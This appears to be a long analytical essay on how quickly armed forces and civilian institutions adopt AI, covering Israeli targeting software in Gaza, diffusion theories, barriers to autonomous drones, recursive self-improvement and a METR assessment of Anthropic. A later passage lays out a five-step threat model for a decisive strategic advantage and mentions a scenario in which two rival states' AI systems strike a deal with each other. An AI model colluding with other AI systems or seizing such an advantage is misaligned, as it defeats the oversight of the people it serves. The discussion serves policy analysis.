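If the army in this example makes twenty times as many strikes, each as deadly as before, it kills twenty times as many civilians. If the software also halves the harm from each strike, the total is still ten times what it was. The total falls below its original level only if expected deaths per strike drop from 2 to below 0.1. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage, while some internal critics said that AI had driven up the death toll. These claims could both be true, since the total can rise even as the harm from each strike falls.

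A longer target list leads to more strikes only if the army was short of targets, rather than bombs or aircraft. The Post's reporting supports Sullivan on this point. Two people familiar with the campaign said that the target bank ran low after the first wave of bombing, and that Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break.

The example also assumes a constant limit on civilian deaths per strike, but in Gaza the limit seems to have risen. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the army would accept one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, said that in the recent war the army would accept about 15 for a low-level militant. People chose that policy, and it would have raised the death toll even without AI. No published figures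 separate its effect from the effect of having more targets.

Sullivan says that civilian casualties could rise this way "without ever violating the governing legal standard". That fairly describes proportionality, but the law imposes other duties too. He discussed one in *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, which is broader than a test for a single attack. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying that a target is military. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of targeting can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping these checks. These duties give lawyers grounds to question how an army produces its targets, though they don't cap the total number of deaths.

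Other critics reject the assumption that the targets were lawful. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violated humanitarian law. For the sake of argument, Sullivan assumes that the targets were lawful, because he thinks outsiders cannot find out how accurate the systems were.

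### Secrecy and the accuracy of Lavender

Errors in military AI can be harder for outsiders to detect than errors in civilian AI. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and researchers with access to patient records could prove that Epic's sepsis tool missed most cases. Outsiders have no such records for Lavender, and they can't even settle what it is. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that made the system's name public, described it as an AI targeting system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza with little human oversight. The IDF says it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

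The best-known accuracy figure for Lavender is 90%, which anonymous intelligence sources gave to journalists. According to Abraham's article, in a passage that iSideWith reposted, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand about two weeks into the war. When they found that Lavender was right about 90% of them, the army approved its sweeping use. Even if the figure is correct, 1,000 of every 10,000 people the system marked would have had no link to Hamas. The figure also measures only affiliation with Hamas, not whether a strike hit the intended person or who else was in the building.

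The checks on the software matter as much as the software, and the Post's sources said they had loosened. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one at the start of the war, and one soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. If so, we can learn less about the targets Israel struck from an accuracy figure for Lavender than we could if analysts had kept checking them carefully.

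Much of this was hidden from senior Israeli officers too. The Post reported that commanders who received intelligence reports weren't told whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. In their April 2026 interview, Frazier and Sullivan discuss "epistemic uncertainty" alongside secrecy as a limit on oversight, because sometimes nobody has the relevant information. After an air strike, there may be no reliable way to establish who was in the building. In a 2024 article, Sullivan wrote that neural networks work so differently from human reasoning that even an expert with full access may be unable to say why one picked a particular target. Declassifying Lavender would help with the secrecy but not with these other two problems.

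None of this shows that the software made more mistakes than people would have. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, long before Lavender. A comparison would require error rates for human analysts and for the software on similar targets, and no army has published them. In the United States, classification and the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court, make such data even harder to obtain. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex of "special initiatives". Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from insiders, although Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

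### Faster, or only less checked

Sullivan's article claims that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilian institutions and with weaker checks. Either claim could be true without the other. An army might spend 15 years developing a classified targeting system that no outsider ever examines. It might also adopt software for ordering spare parts within months and check it thoroughly, because workshop staff soon notice when a part is missing.

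Israel's experience supports the claim about weak checks much better than the claim about speed. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Gospel, had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when Yossi Sariel, its most enthusiastic advocate of AI, took command in February 2021. Mass use in Gaza began more than two years later. The path from first experiments to heavy use therefore took roughly a decade, much slower than the "full sprint" that Sullivan describes. Adopting AI did, however, bring the deep reorganisation that Narayanan considers the slowest stage of diffusion. By October 2023, according to one of the Post's sources, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Its leaders had also cut Arabic specialists and removed several commanders whom they considered resistant to AI.

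The Pentagon's memo, by contrast, is mainly relevant to speed, and it states an intention. Neither example compares armed forces with hospitals or banks using the same measure of adoption.

Sullivan's conclusion that civilian rules will not work for military AI depends only on the claim about weak checks. Disclosure rules work in civilian life because customers, researchers and courts can act on what companies reveal about their AI's performance. If the military classifies its results, those groups have nothing to act on, however slowly it adopted the system. Sullivan could therefore be right even if Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades also holds for armed forces.

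## The case that militaries adopt AI slowly too

Most researchers who expect slow adoption agree with Sullivan that armed forces want AI. But they doubt that a large, old organisation can absorb it quickly, because the organisation has to find the money, retrain its people and change how it fights before a new tool makes much difference.

### Money and the capacity to change

Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* set out adoption-capacity theory, which uses two variables to explain why some military innovations spread widely and others hardly at all. *Financial intensity* is what an innovation costs to adopt, and it is lower when civilian companies already make the underlying technology. *Organisational capital* is a force's capacity for change. It is higher in forces that spend money on experiments and view their purpose broadly, and lower in forces that are old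 and full of groups that can block reform.

An innovation can be expensive without requiring much reorganisation, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but did not require armed forces to reorganise much. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet some long-established militant groups never adopted it, while newer ones did. Aircraft carriers required both money and a navy willing to reorganise around aircraft, and few countries have ever operated many of them.

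On this theory, different kinds of military AI spread at different speeds. The table below rates four kinds on Horowitz's variables. The ratings are not his, but the last two rows follow Steckler's distinction between uncrewed jets, which largely extend what air forces already do, and large numbers of cheap drones, which require new supply lines, training and tactics.

| Kind of military AI | Cost | Reorganisation needed | Expected spread |
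|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for paperwork and summaries | Low, because civilian firms have built it | Little | Fast and wide |
| Software that proposes targets to a headquarters | Moderate, mostly for data and computing | Moderate, within a few staffs | Fairly fast where intelligence is already good |
| Uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters | High | Fairly little | Limited to rich air forces |
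| Cheap autonomous drones in large numbers | Low for each drone, high in total | A great deal | Fast in new or desperate forces, slow in old ones |

So the theory allows for fast adoption in some cases. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI could spread quickly to militaries around the world if civilian companies kept leading its development, which would narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. He also saw reasons this might not happen, such as the cost of computing. Sullivan's main example, targeting software in Gaza, belongs in the second row, where Horowitz's variables give no strong reason to expect delay.

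In their 2023 article *Engines of power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, object that this prediction of a narrowing gap relies on too low a standard for adoption. They point out that an army has not electrified just because it has bought one dynamo.

### What electricity did to armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe call the effect of a technology like electricity on armed forces a *general-purpose military transformation*. They expect it to be broad, because the technology improves many parts of a force instead of producing one decisive weapon. They also expect it to be slow, because each use needs further inventions, new skills and reorganisation. Part of the effect is indirect, as when electric power let civilian factories mass-produce aircraft for the world wars. Most of the technology's development happens in civilian industry, because civilians have far more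 uses for it than soldiers do, so the forces that gain most are those backed by strong industry.

Engineers had a dynamo by 1866 and a transformer by 1886. Inventors and journalists predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies, but what armed forces got from electricity was searchlights, better gunnery and, above all, better communications. Even Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who held patents on electrical devices and spent years urging the navy to electrify, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever" (noted in an early draft of Ding and Dafoe, 2021). Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships that same year.

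Radio spread unevenly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless sets by 1900, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a "patchy global network". Aircraft got radios towards the end of the First World War, but they worked badly. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938, 50 years after Hertz's demonstration. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers were used to being out of reach of land while at sea and saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

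Armed forces also had to follow civilian industry. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts even as civilian industry moved to alternating current. Running separate power systems became so expensive that the Army eventually accepted the civilian standard. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude is a recent example of the military's dependence on civilian industry.

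Russia had a strong army but a weak electrical industry. Its military trained scientists, paid for research and subsidised manufacturers, but the country still imported critical parts, and the First World War cut off the supply. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian radio messages, learned the Russians' marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

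Russia was also poorer than Britain and may have had a more conservative military culture, either of which could explain its failure with electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries' submarines. A submarine has few uses, and building a good one takes a small group of specialists rather than a whole industry. If poverty or culture were the problem, Russia should have failed with submarines too. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign boat, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. Still, a comparison of two countries and two technologies can't rule out every other explanation.

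In the early draft, Ding and Dafoe write that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that they have only one historical case, that electricity had nothing like AI's autonomy, and that waiting times for new general-purpose technologies may be getting shorter.

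The history of electricity also includes early use in war. Radio was used in a naval war 16 years after Hertz's laboratory experiments. Armed forces began relying heavily on AI to find targets, first in Gaza and then in Iran, ten to fifteen years after the deep-learning breakthroughs, so those campaigns do not refute the comparison with electricity. The comparison is good evidence that armed forces follow the ordinary pattern of adoption, but not that they are slower than civilians. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet aimed and fired its guns from a central electrical system, while American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s.

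### Steckler's eight barriers

In his study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler asks what would slow the US military's adoption of AI. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities, and drew on his own Army service. His case study is the autonomous drone, which can navigate, make decisions and carry out a complex mission without human control. He identifies eight overlapping barriers and considers how each would change in a total war with an equally powerful opponent, such as China.

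| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Strong at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Reformers have tried to speed up weapons buying since 1960, with minor results | Shrink quickly |
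| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone, the Global Hawk | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but shortages of parts remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew within a year of its contract but needed six more years of development and tests | Faster, down to a minimum standard of safety |
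| Integration complexities | A US warship captain put off installing an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 | Remains hard, however urgent the need |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but human approval stays |

A government at war can pass a budget or suspend a purchasing rule within a day, but it can't build a factory that fast. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Ukraine has spent years trying to replace Chinese drone parts and has not finished.

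Integration is also slow, because militaries have to keep thousands of drones from colliding with aircraft and artillery shells, allocate radio frequencies so that friendly jammers do not bring the drones down, and keep charged batteries moving to the front. Even proven equipment takes time to integrate. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, whose best pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, during which it lost aircraft to crashes linked to pilot error.

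The Barrier Removal Board in Hegseth's January memo can waive many rules, but it can't fix a shortage of batteries or teach a battalion new tactics. Steckler also thinks cutting tests can backfire. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. If untested equipment fails, soldiers may get hurt or stop using it, and the Pentagon will have bought AI faster without getting more of it into use. The captain in the table already had the software available, but he held off because he was unsure about relying on an AI system in combat.

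Steckler studied autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest uses of AI, so the military looks slower in his work than it would if he had studied software. A program that summarises intelligence needs no factory, catapult or radio frequency, and he accepts that such tools are simpler to build and scale, though they still need reliable models, computing power and their users' trust. He also works at GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe directed and where Ding was a researcher when they wrote their first draft, so his agreement with them is not entirely independent.

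### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

Steckler's main example of cultural inertia is a programme that his own squadron took part in. It began with a success in Iraq in 2006, when the Army's Task Force ODIN paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The colonel in charge, A.T. Ball, estimated that missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked together. The task force kept changing its equipment and gave each aircraft whatever job the mission required. Some drones watched an area continuously, while others relayed radio messages over the horizon.

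In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, but its aims were narrower. It wanted to replace the old scout helicopters it was retiring. It picked the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. The drone would spot targets and mark them with a laser while the helicopter stayed behind cover. One officer said the aim was to give drone operators a "gun pilot mentality". According to Steckler, nobody asked whether the Apache pilots should change how they fought.

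The pairing worked badly. A Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, so the helicopters often had to leave without it. Apache crews were busy with their own sensors and had little attention to spare for a drone with a faulty connection. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, said infantry units had seen the drone as a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed.

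The Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Junior leaders who saw the problem had no good way to report it, and the promotion system rewarded those who reported success. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its persistence with the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the pairing, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

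The case shows how misleading official adoption can be. For a decade, the Army could truthfully say that it had combined drones with attack helicopters, even though crews avoided using them together. The Army had also repeated the mistake of the factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else. Culture was one cause, but crews also had good reason to leave the Shadow behind, because it was an old surveillance drone badly suited to the job. They might have accepted a better drone. The crews were right to resist their leaders' enthusiasm, which complicates any plan to speed up adoption by overriding reluctant units.

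### Why war is short of data and clear judgement

Even a good AI system may disappoint in combat. Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from the economics of decisions in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He describes machine learning as cheap prediction, where prediction broadly means filling in missing information. A weather model can use data to predict rain, but you need judgement about what matters to decide whether you would rather get wet or carry an umbrella. As prediction gets cheaper, good data and clear judgement become more valuable.

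Companies get useful data and clear goals from stable institutions. A ride-hailing firm has standard maps, records of millions of earlier trips and a settled idea of what a successful trip is. In war, the enemy hides, plants decoys and changes tactics, and major wars are too rare to supply many past examples. Commanders, politicians and allies may also disagree about which targets are legitimate or what would count as winning.

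Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a task that does not change quickly. He finds that war meets almost none of them. The exception is tolerance for error. Commanders accept mistakes that a bank would not, though not in a hostage rescue or a decision about nuclear weapons. If AI speeds up the fighting, as its supporters expect, it also makes the task change faster, which makes AI harder to rely on.

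Lindsay still expects militaries to use AI. He thinks it will work best where military life most resembles civilian life, in logistics, personnel, medicine, administration and intelligence analysis. He also expects it to make armed forces depend more on people, who will have to repair the systems, find data for them and decide when to ignore them. He expects enemies to adapt by corrupting the data or by moving the fight to places and targets the systems weren't trained for.

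One of Lindsay's eight conditions is that the task should not need long chains of reasoning or common sense. This condition matters less now, because models have become much better at both since he wrote. But better reasoning does not help a drone distinguish a plywood tank from a real one if its camera can't show the difference. The targeting campaigns in Gaza and Iran are a bigger challenge to his theory, although they involve sorting stored intelligence, the kind of office work he expects AI to do well. They suggest that an armed force can use AI without the clear judgement he describes. If Israeli analysts did loosen their checks on Lavender, as the Washington Post's sources said, poor judgement made the system more dangerous without slowing its use.

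In *The Case for Caution* (2025), Morgan Plummer, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, bases a policy on similar premises. He argues that success in business shows only that AI works where data is plentiful and mistakes waste time or money. On this view, the Pentagon's slowness protects it from adopting new technology too eagerly. In the 1950s the Army reorganised itself into "Pentomic" divisions, each with five battle groups, to fight with small nuclear weapons. The weapons proved politically unusable, the battle groups were too small for long combat, and the Army spent nearly a decade on the change. In the early 2000s it began redesigning its forces around automated vehicles under a programme called Future Combat Systems. The technology did not mature, and the Army cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars.

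Plummer's examples are better evidence for caution than for a forecast of slow change. They show that an army can reorganise on its leaders' orders before a technology works, which would be unusual for the factories and hospitals in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Hegseth's call for an "AI-first" force could lead to the same kind of early reorganisation. Plummer would use AI now for intelligence, logistics, training and administration, but would wait until soldiers trust it before redesigning units around it.

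### What war changes

Ukraine's experience is hard to reconcile with a forecast of decades. Before 2022 its military took one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. Some senior commanders dismissed small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and later resisted drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, because both looked crude. Russia gained an early advantage, and demand from the front overrode the commanders' doubts. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about equipment failing because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

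According to Ding and Dafoe, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Woodrow Wilson to get the US Navy to adopt radio widely. But when a small American company won a contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, US forces were using it in combat within a year.

But the technology that spread fastest in Ukraine was the cheap, human-piloted drone. Many of these drones now carry some AI, for example to keep flying towards a chosen target after losing the radio link, but Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Steckler expects the same in a larger war, because commanders who need weapons immediately will choose simple, reliable ones over autonomous ones that might not work. Urgency can therefore speed up the spread of drones more than the spread of autonomy.

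Not every war creates enough urgency, either. American troops in Iraq asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and hundreds of people died because the vehicles were delayed for several years. The Army and Marine Corps fought there and in Afghanistan for years before starting serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. Even in the Second World War, when the United States had two years to prepare before joining, it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

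Steckler accepts that an existential threat would remove most political and bureaucratic resistance. He still wants the Pentagon to train people and secure supplies beforehand, because a war might end before the Pentagon could catch up. Sullivan thinks fear of a rival is already enough to make armed forces hurry in peacetime. Steckler offers some support for this view, noting that competition with China and the war in Ukraine helped get procurement reform through Congress. But the United States still has neither its own supply of drone parts nor enough trained operators for the millions of drones the Army wants.

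## The case that AI is abnormal in every sector

Sullivan and Steckler both attribute the speed of military adoption to the nature of armed forces. Scott Alexander thinks the nature of AI matters more. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he argues that people use AI without waiting for their institutions, that AI can help organisations integrate it, and that it may soon speed up research into better AI. If he is right, AI will break the historical pattern in every sector, so an exception for armed forces is too narrow.

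### Adoption without permission

Alexander expects the most aggressive users to set the pace of adoption, because a doctor can use ChatGPT without the hospital's approval. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most careful users. His example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 its makers released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. They withdrew it briefly, and after they restored it, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. The episode shows a company and its users carrying on after a spectacular failure, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about high-stakes tasks, because few of those questions can have had serious consequences.

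Alexander also mentions a study that found AI tools made programmers slower. He argues that if tools that slow people down spread this fast, useful ones will spread even faster. But the same study is also a reason not to treat adoption as a sign of benefit. The US Army, for example, kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for a decade and gained little from it.

Alexander next argues that AI can help with reorganisation, the slowest stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. A language model can write the code that connects it to an old records system, draft new procedures and coach the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. He admits that industry will be harder, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but he expects AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork. *AI is not normal technology*, the 2026 reply that covers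 much of the same ground, adds that earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI emulates it, so electricity may be the wrong comparison.

This works best against delays caused by the time skilled work takes. It works less well when the cause is a conflict or a missing permission, because a hospital's doctors can reject a new staffing plan however quickly AI drafts it. In 2025 people also still did much of the skilled work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere.

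Alexander also doubts that safety explains why self-driving cars took two decades to develop. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. He attributes the delay to AI needing far more data than people do, and sees no reason why that should last.

But proving that a self-driving car is safe also adds to the delay. Because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, even a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would need a vast number of test miles before anyone could show that it killed fewer people than human drivers do. More efficient learning doesn't reduce that testing, but a government can decide to go without the proof, as Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon might.

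### How AI could speed up its own development

Alexander thinks AI laboratories are the most important adopters. They face little regulation, their staff are very good at using AI, and they can use a new model as soon as it works. Recursive self-improvement would therefore begin there.

A laboratory can get faster without setting off a runaway process. The invented numbers below show the difference for a laboratory that takes 12 months to develop its first generation of models.

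| Invented case | Months for each of four generations | Total months |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |
| AI doubles the speed of research once | 12, 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| Each generation doubles the speed again | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Each generation doubles the speed, but the next takes twice as much work | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |

In the third case, the total would never pass 24 months, however many generations followed. Some limit, such as a shortage of chips or the time it takes to train a model, would eventually stop this. In the last case, AI does more and more of the research, but progress doesn't speed up, because the problems get harder at the same rate.

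Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do a gradually growing share of AI research, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, but he doesn't find this reassuring, and he compares the growth to the slope of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down.

### From a laboratory's lead to a decisive advantage

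In an appendix, Alexander objects to leaving military AI out of the analysis. The American armed forces get their most advanced AI from companies such as OpenAI and Google, so a government that fears falling behind militarily will hesitate to restrain those companies. On this view, military AI cannot be a separate exception, because military rivalry also affects how governments treat civilian AI.

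Self-improvement would raise the stakes of that rivalry. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to dominate the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. The argument that a state with the best AI could gain such a lead requires five steps.

1. A laboratory in one country begins to improve its AI much faster than its rivals, and a head start of months becomes a large gap in capability.
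2. The government gets to use the new models, and the rival state can't steal or reproduce them in time.
3. The models find a way to defeat the rival's forces, including any nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.
4. The government turns that discovery into working weapons and trained units before the rival catches up or attacks first.
5. The government uses the advantage, or threatens to, and the rival gives way.

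If all five hold, slow diffusion elsewhere hardly matters, because one country could win before most hospitals, or even most of its own battalions, had reorganised around AI.

Steckler's barriers apply at the fourth step. Suppose one state is a year ahead in AI and both states need three years to field a new weapon. The leader has it in year three and the rival in year four, so the lead survives, but the rival has had three years to notice the danger and respond. If the rival needs only two years to field the weapon, both have it in year three and the lead is gone. A state with better laboratories but weaker factories could lose its advantage this way.

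Even a real monopoly may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It did not dominate the world, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders did not try.

A cyberattack would be the fastest way to bring new AI into war, because it needs no factory and few new units. AI that could shut down an enemy's air defences and communications would avoid most of the barriers that slow autonomous drones. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real networks, some of which might have no outside connection. Against a nuclear power, the attack would have to stop almost every missile, including those on submarines at sea.

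Alexander answers that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to clear such obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might deal with several of Steckler's barriers, though better advice would not immediately supply missing drone parts. Alexander also doubts that the winner would necessarily be a government. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on an AI system for defense against the other, and the two systems make a deal.

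### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to both building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them, even if a better model can suggest more.

They also think we should measure power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, instead of "intelligence". They would compare AI with people who have AI to help them, instead of with people working alone, because people have always gained power through their tools.

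*AI is not normal technology* responds with the history of chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but consider chess a special case, because fast calculation decides the game. *AI is not normal technology* adds two more cases. People could predict protein structures with about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. In 2026 an OpenAI model also disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Both cases count against the claim that AI can far surpass people at only a few tasks, although neither required an organisation such as a hospital or an army to reorganise.

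The comparison with AI-assisted people is also a weak reply to the argument for a decisive advantage. In a war, both sides would have people using AI, and the danger is that one side's AI would be much better. Narayanan and Kapoor did not address that case because they excluded military AI.

They claim that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the outside limits are that firm, self-improvement should make no difference. The footnote makes most sense as an admission that they aren't certain the limits would hold. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. Evidence of self-improvement should therefore matter more to their readers than the guide's advice about ignoring breakthroughs suggests.

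### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

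The estimate relies on an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look steeper, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

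METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In rough terms, Anthropic now makes 1.9 years of progress in a year, and AI's help accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years.

Outsiders could easily have missed Anthropic's speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone also fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. Anthropic's public statements did little to reveal the speed-up either. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that the speed-up was "not yet by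 a factor of 2", while figures in its private report implied 1.97.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so the public has to take much of METR's judgement on trust. The redactions are also relevant to the second step towards a decisive advantage, because they suggest that Anthropic's lead depends partly on keeping its methods secret.

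A doubling of speed matches the second row of the table above. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both forecasts assume that a trend about a year old will continue.

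Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, which now looks much too confident. Their expectation of a gradual rise in automation has held up better. METR's result also does not refute their main claim about diffusion, because it concerns one laboratory and tasks with clear answers. Lindsay argued that goals in war are often unclear, so doubling progress on well-specified tasks need not double progress in command.

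### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind also credits AI with helping to build better AI. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and links this help to faster releases. But a company can release models more often without improving them faster, and AI can help in all these ways without speeding up progress, as the last row of the table shows. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence about speed because it includes a measurement.

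The first step towards a decisive advantage requires a widening gap between rivals, which could happen if one laboratory speeds up more than the others. But a gap between Anthropic and Google would not give the United States a lead over China, because both companies are American.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that is fairly easy to check. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think that much of the future is random and that good forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee. Alexander sees no reason to put that limit at the human level. He argues that human forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and later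 when they found better ways to combine forecasts.

When *AI is not normal technology* appeared in 2026, the prediction had not yet failed, but the margin was shrinking. The reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had already passed the median member of the public. They still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, by about 20%. That gap equalled roughly a year of progress at the recent rate, and the institute projected that the models would match superforecasters in mid-2027.

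Parity with human forecasters would not settle the argument, because AI should then stall if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy and pull ahead if they aren't. Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that AI will improve human forecasters too. People could then turn any defeat back into a tie by copying the AI's answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording rules that out, since a leading AI forecaster is hardly a "simple" tool.

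## How fast civilian use is growing

Alexander thinks AI is already spreading unusually fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people confuse having access to AI with using it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026, most of them American, settle part of this dispute. The number of users has grown quickly, but users still do most of their work without AI, and few employers report any effect on output or jobs.

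### How many firms use AI

Nearly all working-age Americans have access to generative AI at home. Chatbots have free versions, and *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) cites official data showing that 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022. Access at work depends more on the employer.

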